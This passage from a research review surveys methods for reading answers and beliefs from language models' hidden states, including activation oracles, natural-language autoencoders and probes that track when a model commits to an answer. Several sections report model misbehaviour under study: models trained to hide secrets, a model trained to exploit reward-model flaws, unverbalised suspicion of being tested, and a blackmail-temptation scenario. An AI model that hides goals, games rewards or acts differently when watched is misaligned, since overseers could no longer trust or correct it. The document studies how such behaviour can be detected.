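The researchers put the other labelled claims in the prompt, followed by the claim in question and "I think this Claim is", and read the probability of the label. P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities of all the labels. If each of four labels has a probability of 0.9, P(D) is −0.42. If each has 0.5, it is −2.77, so the first set is more coherent.

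Giving every claim the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts the number of logical conflicts, I(D), such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "True":

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the search makes small changes. It begins with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any conflicts. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), which allows later steps to undo early mistakes. T shrinks as the search goes on.

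CCS tests each contrast pair separately. Mutual predictability tests how well all the labels fit together, so a claim's label can depend on which other claims are in the set. ICM also reintroduces answer words as outputs. Their ordinary meanings help with the sign problem, because a model that has learned how "True" is normally used should give a set of correct labels a higher probability than the same set reversed.

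The table compares ICM with CCS and with training on labels from outside the model. The three tasks were judging solutions to GSM8K problems, judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, and deciding which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The outside labels were reference answers for the first two tasks and ordinary human judgments for the third.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
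|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The CCS results use its best layer and the better of its two signs, which favours CCS. The comparison also favours ICM in one way, because ICM used its labels to train the whole model further, while CCS trained only a linear probe. The ICM figures therefore describe the retrained model, not the original.

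Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It cannot discover which concept a researcher has in mind unless the model already associates that concept with the task.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why coherence can help. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a set of behaviours. The more probable a set is, the fewer bits it takes to describe in a code based on the model. For example, a set with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten bits. Preferring coherent labels therefore means preferring the labels with the shortest description.

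That preference could also favour a widespread misconception if the model learned from many texts that repeat it. ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA is evidence that this need not happen, but Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training data, which may have contained the test questions.

### When truth is not the easiest pattern to find

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised methods look better than they are. These datasets often contain no feature more prominent than truth, have equal numbers of each answer, and include only questions to which the model can give a definite answer. The researchers built datasets that each lacked one of these properties and used them to test a range of unsupervised methods, along with methods that train a model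 on easy labelled questions and apply it to hard ones. No method performed reliably well on any of the three kinds of dataset. Combining the two approaches, or combining several models, recovered only part of the lost performance.

Moral and political questions could easily present all three difficulties at once. The views of a party or a public figure may be more prominent in the hidden states than any view the model itself holds, the model may answer no to most of the proposals, and some questions may have no definite answer. Unlike a knowledge test, these questions have no answer key that would show that the method had found the wrong feature.

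## Can hidden states be translated into ordinary language?

CCS and its successors choose among answers that someone has fixed or sampled beforehand. A description in ordinary language could show more, for example that a model treats a question as confused. An activation decoder is a language model that researchers use or train to describe in words the hidden states of another model, called the target. (Some papers call the decoder an activation verbalizer, but the term doesn't refer to chosen answer words here.) The main difficulty is that a decoder can use its own knowledge to write a plausible description that the hidden state doesn't support.

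### The vocabulary applied to a middle layer

The simplest way to get words out of a hidden state is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020 and which needs no decoder. A model normally uses its stored word vectors to turn only its last hidden state into word probabilities. The logit lens applies the same calculation to h_ℓ, the hidden state at an earlier layer ℓ. Middle layers may represent words differently from the last layer, which can make these probabilities misleading. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues (2023) therefore replaces h_ℓ with A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ, a correction learned separately for each layer. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones.

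With either lens, the output is a distribution over the vocabulary, so the problem of answer words returns inside the network. In the logit lens, the log-odds at layer ℓ are

δ_ℓ = (w_yes − w_no) · h_ℓ

δ_ℓ can clearly favour one word even when both are very improbable, just as it can at the last layer. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it also learns to reproduce any bias towards the word "no" in that output.

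A lens also scores single tokens, but many concepts take several tokens to express. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) computes a direction for each candidate phrase from the phrase's text and compares it with the hidden state. It also tests whether the ranking changes with a different hidden state and the same candidates. The method can rank only the candidate phrases it is given.

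### Hidden states inside a prompt

Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), lets a model write freely about a hidden state. The researcher runs the target model on a text and copies the hidden state at one token. A second model then continues a prompt such as "The name of the city is", with the copied state replacing one of its own hidden states. If the second model is a copy of the target, it needs no training.

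LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), trains the decoder to answer questions. The training conversations come from a target model instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder receives one layer's hidden states for a whole stretch of the conversation, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the answer that follows from the instruction.

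Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training to about a million examples. An activation oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder token for each hidden state, and a question. At each placeholder, the program adds the target's hidden state v to the oracle's own hidden state h, after scaling v to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

If h has length 5 and v has length 200, the added vector also has length 5. This lets the oracle handle hidden states from different layers and sources.

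The oracles learned from three kinds of task: answering LatentQA questions, answering yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after those whose hidden states they received. The last task needs no labels, so it can use any text. It also trains the oracle to recover the target's input from hidden states, which makes it harder to tell whether a correct answer reveals anything more than that input.

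### Descriptions that must rebuild the hidden state

Questions with known answers cover only a small part of what a hidden state might contain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check a description of a hidden state, because nobody knows what the state encodes. The company's researchers therefore train a second model to reconstruct the hidden state from the description.

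*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating hidden states into ordinary language using two models. The decoder receives a single hidden state h, with no question and no access to the original text, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only these passages and computes a vector ĥ. Both models are trained to minimize the squared distance |h − ĥ|². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the decoder learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h.

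The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average |h − ĥ|² / average |h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. An FVE of 0.7 means the reconstructor's error is 30% of what it would be if it always output the average. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of ordinary texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which raised FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. A penalty then kept the decoder close to that style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning. But for the summaries, the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking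 about", which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

### Could the decoder have answered from the text?

A decoder can give a correct answer in three ways. The target may have computed the answer and stored it in the hidden state. The hidden state may contain only the input text, from which the decoder computes the answer itself. Or the decoder may guess based on what it has learned about similar cases. Only the first way gives a researcher information about the target beyond what its input provides.

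Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether existing benchmarks can separate these explanations. They define privileged information as facts about the target that only its internal states reveal. Their first test used simple facts, such as the currency of the United States, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and decoder. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question without the hidden states.

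They also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the hidden states at layer 15, then gave an ordinary Llama model the rebuilt text and the question. The table shows the share of correct answers. The decoder results are averages over hidden states from layers 1 to 15.

| Fact | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 31% | 82% | 82% |
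| Country of a food | 45% | 21% | 58% | 59% |
| Position of an athlete | 66% | 41% | 59% | 58% |
| Sport of an athlete | 84% | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| Maker of a product | 67% | 32% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 28% | 43% | 42% |

On average, the LatentQA decoder and the text-only baseline were both 64% accurate. The scoring slightly favoured the decoders, because it counted only the first 20 tokens and the text-only model often gave wordier answers. The results show that the decoder could have scored this well without any privileged information, though they do not prove that it worked by rebuilding the text.

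A decoder from a different model family, with different knowledge, would be a natural control. However, when Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B to decode Llama's hidden states, Ministral was right at most 20% of the time on any of the six tasks.

### Facts that only the target knows

Li and colleagues then invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. They trained the target, but not the decoder, on biographies of these people. In the first version of the data, a person's name hinted at the attributes. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they invented both the names and the attributes.

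The LatentQA decoder named the right country for 72% of people in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third. In the third version, both decoders scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them. When the LatentQA decoder received hidden states from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, apparently because it inferred them from the names.

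The researchers also reversed the roles, so that the decoder had learned about the invented people and the target had not. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, because the target had no information about these people. The LatentQA decoder was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Lucky guesses could explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes got one attempt for every layer of the decoder. But the decoder was clearly reporting what it had learned itself as if it came from the target.

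More varied training helps a little. Karvonen and colleagues built their own data for the shuffled test that Li and colleagues circulated in 2025. For the downloadable models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained decoder to about 14% with an activation oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%. The oracles had never seen the biographies, and the names gave no useful hints, so some of the information must have come from the target's hidden states.

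The decoder also may not be the only cause of these low scores. The targets answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The hidden states may therefore not have contained the facts in a form that any decoder could easily read.

### Recovering a secret

Models trained to keep a secret offer a more practical test, because the researcher knows what the decoder should find. Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds in 2025. One gives hints about a word but never writes it. Another behaves as if the user were of a particular gender but denies knowing which. The third follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it.

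Karvonen and colleagues gave an activation oracle the hidden states from prompts designed to extract the secret, then asked it one direct question. It found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. It found the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. Both earlier methods used the logit lens. The instruction is a weaker test than the word because it appears in the prompt, though in encoded form.

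Black-box methods, which use only the target model's text, remained competitive. The best one had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks and did worse on the third. Even models trained to deny a secret when asked may therefore reveal it when writing the user's side of the conversation.

An oracle's answer is more reliable when the oracle repeats it across samples. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers for each secret-word case. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of the ten answers agreed, accuracy was 94.3%. Keeping only these cases removed most of the errors in this task, but it can't remove errors where the oracle keeps guessing the same wrong word.

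Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural-language autoencoders on a secret that was harder to uncover. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score replies during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. An AI agent with access to the autoencoder's descriptions could sometimes identify the cause of the model's odd behaviour without seeing its training data. Some of the descriptions named the study.

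This result is open to Li and colleagues' objection, because the decoder began as a copy of the model with the secret and so had learned about the same study. The researchers interpret the descriptions as the target's latent knowledge, but some of that information could have come from the decoder's own weights. A decoder made from the model before it learned the secret would be a better control. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that this is feasible, since autoencoders trained for an original model still worked on lightly retrained versions, with little loss of FVE.

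### Descriptions that do better than the text

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case where descriptions did beat a text-only baseline. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 phrasings tested, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight hidden states than when it read the text itself.

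They call this latent knowledge, meaning information the model represents but does not report when asked. The evidence is suggestive, but the decoder had extra training in describing texts, which the text-only model lacked. The decoder may have partly recovered the text from the hidden state and used that training to draw such conclusions from it. The information was available in the text, because the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

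A second test concerned the cause of an answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from a description of the hidden state at the last square whether the square had influenced the model. Scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not afterwards, and changes to the decoder's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

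### A good reconstruction can contain false claims

Autoencoders often invent details. For a text about Korean history, for instance, one description included a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than specific claims, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. They could check only claims about the input text, because nobody can look up what the model was considering.

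Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness follows from the training objective. Reconstruction requires only that a description contain enough information to identify the hidden state. If the decoder mentioned the same nonexistent source for every text on Korean dynasties, the reconstructor could learn that the mention indicated this topic, and the false claim would help reconstruction.

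Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying a hidden state and describing it truthfully. The test used one released autoencoder, whose own reconstructor turned each description into a vector. From each pair of descriptions, the test picked the one whose vector was closer to the real hidden state. It picked the description of the right hidden state over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is not clearly better than chance.

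The second comparison matters more to someone who wants to know a model's answer. Two descriptions could be identical except for whether the model approves of the proposal or opposes it. A high FVE would not show that the decoder had got that part right.

The intermediate steps of a calculation pose the same problem. In a 2026 test of the openly released autoencoders, researchers gave the target models about 900 competition mathematics problems and required an immediate answer. They examined the description of the last hidden state before each answer. Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The descriptions included the answer in 84% of those 45 cases, but distinguished it from other numbers in only 42%. In 76%, they at least hinted at a step that could have led to the answer, but only 16% resembled a chain of reasoning. When Gemma answered incorrectly, 14% of the descriptions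 contained such a hint.

Even these hints may not come from the model's own calculation. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up ten descriptions from the problem statement alone, and the reconstructor did as well with the best of them as with the real description. The autoencoders were also too imprecise to reliably track small changes in a problem. When the researchers varied the price in a question about soup cans, guessing the average hidden state gave a smaller error than the autoencoder did for all three models tested. The models may also have done little intermediate reasoning on some problems, leaving nothing for a decoder to find.

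More training may not solve this. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, checking whether descriptions mentioned a plausible solution method. Scores rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training can replace information useful to a person with information more useful for rebuilding the vector.

### The decoder's own "yes" and "no"

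An activation oracle that answers yes-or-no questions can have the same word biases as the model it examines. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. On one task, detecting from a model's reasoning whether it was telling the user what he wanted to hear, the oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83, so the oracle had extracted useful information that its bias toward "No" hid.

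The choice of prompt can also strongly influence a decoder's output, as Li and colleagues warn. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested activation oracles, simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. In one pair of questions, the first asked why the assistant had answered as it did, and the second asked whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The second question supplies a possible reason, which the oracle can repeat without finding it in the hidden state. A simple probe has no prompt, and Bauer and colleagues found that extra training on narrow tasks never made oracles better than linear probes.

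An autoencoder avoids leading questions because it receives no question, but someone must then decide which descriptions count as an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to make this decision when they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply, had another model grade them, and counted the reply as suspicious if even one description indicated suspicion. By this measure, more than 5% of replies were suspicious in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

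The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers made the prompts more or less realistic or shifted the hidden states towards suspicion. Šekrst and Geld object that the same would happen if a hidden state merely registered artificial wording. The rate is also not a degree of belief, because it depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. In a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the rate was lower than the share of replies in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

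## When does a model settle on its answer?

Most of the readings described so far come from a single point, such as the end of the prompt or the last token before the answer. Repeating a reading at every token shows when an answer first appears and whether it later changes. Zhang and colleagues did this with δ, the log-odds between "yes" and "no", while Qwen3-4B worked through short arithmetic problems. Their results also show how much the apparent moment of decision depends on the words used to measure it.

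### Onset, commitment and lead

In the basic task, the model had to say whether a + b + c + d is even by filling in five lines: the two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token before the verdict, the researchers computed the probability that each verdict line would come next, and calculated δ from those probabilities.

The answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the verdict. The commitment time is the earliest token before the onset that meets three conditions: δ favours the answer the model eventually gives, its size is at least a threshold γ, and its sign does not change again before the onset. The lead is the distance between them:

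lead = answer onset − commitment time

Zhang and colleagues set γ to 2, which corresponds to a projected probability of 88%. Suppose the verdict "yes" appears at the sixth token, and δ at the first five is +3.0, −1.0, +1.0, +2.5 and +4.0. The first value is above γ, but δ then turns negative. The third is positive but below γ. The model therefore commits at the fourth token, with a lead of two tokens.

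With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, a model that is interrupted and then allowed to continue writes the same verdict wherever the interruption falls. If it restarts after its tenth token, it has the same text in front of it as before, so it picks the same eleventh token, then the same twelfth, and arrives at the same verdict. This test therefore can't show when the model settled on its answer, because the result would be the same even if the model worked it out only on the last line. δ avoids this problem because it compares both verdicts at the point of interruption, without the lines in between.

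Halfway through the template, the model is about to write a sum, so δ compares two improbable continuations and needs to be checked against the later verdict.

### How early δ settled

In the main experiment, which had four conditions with 64 or 96 problems each, δ committed before the onset in 97 to 100% of replies. In a second run, the researchers controlled the output format more tightly. The table gives the averages in tokens.

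| Task | Onset, main run | Lead, main run | Lead, stricter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Parity, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Parity, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which of two sums is larger | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

A positive lead is weaker evidence than it seems, because the definition allows only commitment times before the onset, which gives every reply that commits a lead of at least one token. The length of the lead is more informative, and it varied greatly with the format. Leads in the main run were also skewed, which the averages don't show. The median lead in the three parity conditions was only 9 or 10 tokens.

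With this template, a reader can tell the verdict once the model has written "parity = even", but the program that detects the onset looks for it only in the last line. A lead of four or five tokens is about the distance from "even" to "yes", and a lead of ten goes back roughly to the total, whose last digit determines the answer. Many of the parity leads are therefore consistent with a model that settles on its answer when the written sums make it obvious.

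The longer leads on the comparison problems are more interesting because they begin before the model has written much. They also persist under a stricter threshold. Raising γ from 2 to 8, which corresponds to a projected probability above 99.9%, shortened the average lead on these problems from 31.1 to 20.8 tokens.

δ also commits early to wrong answers. In the eight comparison problems where this happened, the average lead was 18.6 tokens, compared with 32.9 for correct answers. δ had also changed sign more often on the way to the wrong answers, 5.5 times on average against 0.7.

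### Detecting commitment as it happens

The commitment time can be found only after the reply ends, because δ may change sign at any point before then. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a rule that can be applied during the reply, which is to stop as soon as |δ| is at least 2 and its last three signs agree (or all its signs so far, if there are fewer than three). The answer δ favoured at that point matched the final verdict in 52.1%, 52.1% and 51.0% of replies in the three parity conditions, which is close to chance, and in 95.3% of replies on the comparison problems.

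The rule stopped, on average, less than one token into the reply in all four conditions, calculated by subtracting its average lead from the average onset. On the parity problems, δ therefore showed a confidence of 88% or more before the model had added anything up, and it was right about the verdict half the time. A strong prior for one verdict, regardless of the numbers, would produce this result. On the comparison problems, the model could probably estimate from the prompt which sum was larger.

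Rules tuned on some of the replies and tested on the rest worked much better. In the stricter run, they matched the verdict in 89.5 to 100% of held-out replies. But each rule applied only after the model had completed a set share of the template, 65% in the basic parity task. Using such a rule requires knowing when the model has written the useful lines, which a researcher would not know for a free-form reply.

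### The same reply with different answer words

Zhang and colleagues also recomputed δ for the stricter run, using the bare answer words instead of the full verdict line. The two versions of δ correlated at 0.994 or above in every condition. But the two versions favoured the same answer in only 88.8% of the positions tested with the reworded prompt, and in 92.0% with "affirmative" and "negative" as the answer words.

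A nearly constant offset can explain both figures. If the full line always gave a δ 1.5 higher than the bare word did, the correlation would be perfect, but the two would differ in sign whenever the bare-word δ lay between −1.5 and 0. The commitment time depends on when δ last changes sign, so such an offset can also give the same reply a different commitment time for each wording.

A probe trained to predict δ has the same dependence. Such probes reached correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96 within one parity condition, and a single probe trained on all three conditions did about as well on the hidden states from layer 21. But when the researchers left the reworded prompt out of training, the correlation on that prompt fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. The hidden states contained the information in every condition, but the direction that encoded it changed with the prompt. Matching the averages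 and scales of the hidden states did not fix the poor transfer.

A probe might also predict δ from the model's position in the template, since δ tends to grow as the model proceeds. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to compress each hidden state into two short vectors, one for predicting δ and the other for predicting position. On the basic parity task, the first vector correlated with δ at 0.939 and the second at 0.723, so the two kinds of information are distinguishable but overlap substantially.

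Changing the hidden states had little effect on δ or the written verdict. The researchers pushed the states at layer 24 along the direction that best predicted δ. The strongest push moved δ the intended way in 68% of cases, but by only 0.115 on average, when δ was typically about 2.6 from zero. The sign of δ flipped in 1.6% of cases, and no written verdict changed. The researchers also intervened on attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The heads that best predicted δ did not influence it more than randomly chosen heads.

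These results explain why Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have measured a belief independent of answer words. δ compares particular continuations, so it depends on their wording and length. They also do not claim that the text after the commitment time is irrelevant, since the model may still need it to reach the verdict.

### Reading the answer during long reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied the same question in much larger models that reason freely. They gave DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B multiple-choice questions from two sets: MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains 198 graduate-level science questions. They then tried to predict each model's final letter from the first part of its reasoning, in three ways:

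- An attention probe takes the hidden states of all the tokens so far, learns which ones to weight most heavily, and predicts the letter from the weighted combination.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning off, adds the opening of a final answer, and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses the same technique after every step and calls the resulting series an answer trajectory.
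- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial reasoning and names the answer it points to, or replies "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final letter from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor did so only later. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model's answer is already available internally but the text does not yet reveal it. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, adds that the term does not imply deception. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together, which suggests that the models needed the written reasoning to reach an answer.

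The researchers compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed during the reasoning. A difference near zero means that the answer becomes readable in the text about as fast as it does inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks were closer together for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

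Part of the gap comes from the monitor's prompt, which instructed it to prefer "N/A" to an early guess and to treat a discussion of the options as neutral. A monitor that guessed more readily would have narrowed the gap. But these instructions cannot explain why the probe and the forced answers did so well at the start.

The best attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice on MMLU-Redux with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning, while a linear probe on one token at a time reached 31.9%, not far above chance. The answer therefore does not seem to be readable from every hidden state. This may be why accuracy in *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, which used single-token probes on Gemma-3 27B, stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of reasoning that averaged 260 tokens. That study also used harder questions and trained its probes on the correct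 answers rather than the model's own, so the type of probe may not be the only reason.

An attention probe trained on random labels scored only 28.2%, so the real probe is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising. But it may still have detected the correct option, which was usually also the model's eventual choice, before the model had chosen. The forced answers are better evidence of when the model chooses, because they require the model itself to pick an option.

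In 215 of 522 replies from DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These replies had fewer than half as many changes of course per reasoning step, such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", as the others. However, individual changes of course did not reliably coincide with jumps in the probe's confidence.

Goodfire reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' live rule failed at a similar task on parity problems, but it relied on the raw size of δ, while the probe had learned from thousands of examples how often a given reading matched the final answer.

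### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, the model's final answer can become predictable before the text states it, and how early this happens depends on the problem. Qwen3-4B seems to need its written sums to judge parity, but it can compare two sums almost from the start. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 recalls facts at once but has to work through GPQA-Diamond questions. Both studies predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

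Both studies rely on fixed answers. Forced answering compares the probabilities of four letters, just as δ compares two verdicts, and the attention probe learns to choose among the same four letters.

Results from smaller models and other tasks fit the idea that early answers occur mostly on easy questions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of their reasoning on GSM8K school mathematics problems. The correct answer was available after the first step for fewer than 4% of the problems they eventually solved. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* covers nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems, and reports that internal commitment and the appearance of the answer in the text coincided on 61.9% of steps.

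*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) partially replicated the work of Boppana and colleagues and did not find early answers on MMLU-Redux. Its probe, applied a quarter of the way through the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. This does not clearly contradict the earlier work, because the probe used only 64 tokens at a time and one of the planned controls failed. Boppana and colleagues had also found that answers were harder to read early in smaller models.

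### An early answer can still change

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, argues that being able to read an answer early does not show that the model has settled on it. Dalton had Olmo-3-7B models from three training stages add four- and six-digit numbers, cut off the reasoning after each step, and asked for the sum. Accuracy was often high before any reasoning, fell sharply after the first steps, and recovered near the end. Dalton counts an answer as settled only if it is correct at one cut and at every later one. At most 18.8% of the replies in any group had a settled answer halfway through, and at most 44.4% had one 80% of the way through.

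Interrupting the model may itself cause some of this instability. If the reasoning stops just after "write down 0, carry over 1", the model may give a partial result even though it could still produce the full sum. Forcing an answer can change the answer being measured, as the choice of verbalizers can.

A linear probe's failure to find an answer is poor evidence that the model does not have one. At the end of the prompt, Dalton's linear probes predicted the digits of the sum no better than always guessing the most common digit. Yet on 100 two- and four-digit addition problems, the model immediately gave the correct sum 99% of the time at the first of its three training stages and 98% at the last.

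In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a settled choice can be overturned. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid described in text and forced it to choose among four directions at many points in its reasoning. The model's preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly stated its choice, the preference had typically settled 523 tokens earlier.

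The researchers then added one sentence to the reasoning, saying that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the forced choice in every case where the model had given its eventual direction a probability below 70%. When that probability was 95% or more, the sentence still switched the choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases overall.

Editing the hidden states was much less effective. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from the hidden states of the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. But pushing those states towards a chosen direction produced that direction in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all 12 states with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

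## When does a readout deserve to be called a belief?

A belief would have to be an internal state that both represents an answer and guides behaviour, so predicting a model's verdict before it appears does not show that the model holds one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn this idea into four testable standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees, and the better it meets them overall, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

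### Four standards

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. It matters because true beliefs ought to help explain why a model performs well. If the readings are degrees of belief, a scoring rule such as squared error can measure their accuracy. For example, the probe of Gekhman and colleagues ranked the answers correctly but gave the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of only 0.465. Its squared error there is (1 − 0.465)² = 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from always guessing one half, so 0.465 would be a poor degree of belief.

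Researchers can check a readout's accuracy only on questions they know the answer to. They often most want to ask questions they can't check, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

Coherence means that the readings fit together logically, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and cover combinations of sentences. If a readout gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Proust was a French author" 0.8, it must give their conjunction a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no answers in Huang's experiment do badly by this standard, because the model often answered "no" to both a question and its opposite. But coherence alone is a weak test, since features unrelated to the answer can satisfy it, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for CCS.

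Uniformity means that one procedure works across subjects. A model would not meet this standard if truth lay along the same direction for cities and plants but with the sign reversed, because a single probe could not read both. The regression that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict δ falls short of uniformity even within one subject, because it worked poorly on a reworded prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard. A model might track truth piecemeal, but researchers could not then apply what they learned on known facts to questions they cannot answer.

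Use means that the model relies on the representation as one would rely on a belief. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, its advice should get worse, and it might recommend the newspaper instead. Evidence of use is mixed for the preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma. Strengthening it could control the model's choices, but removing it hardly changed them.

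All four standards apply to a model at one moment. People's beliefs also tend to last from one day to the next, but Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must last too.

### Belief as a way of predicting behaviour

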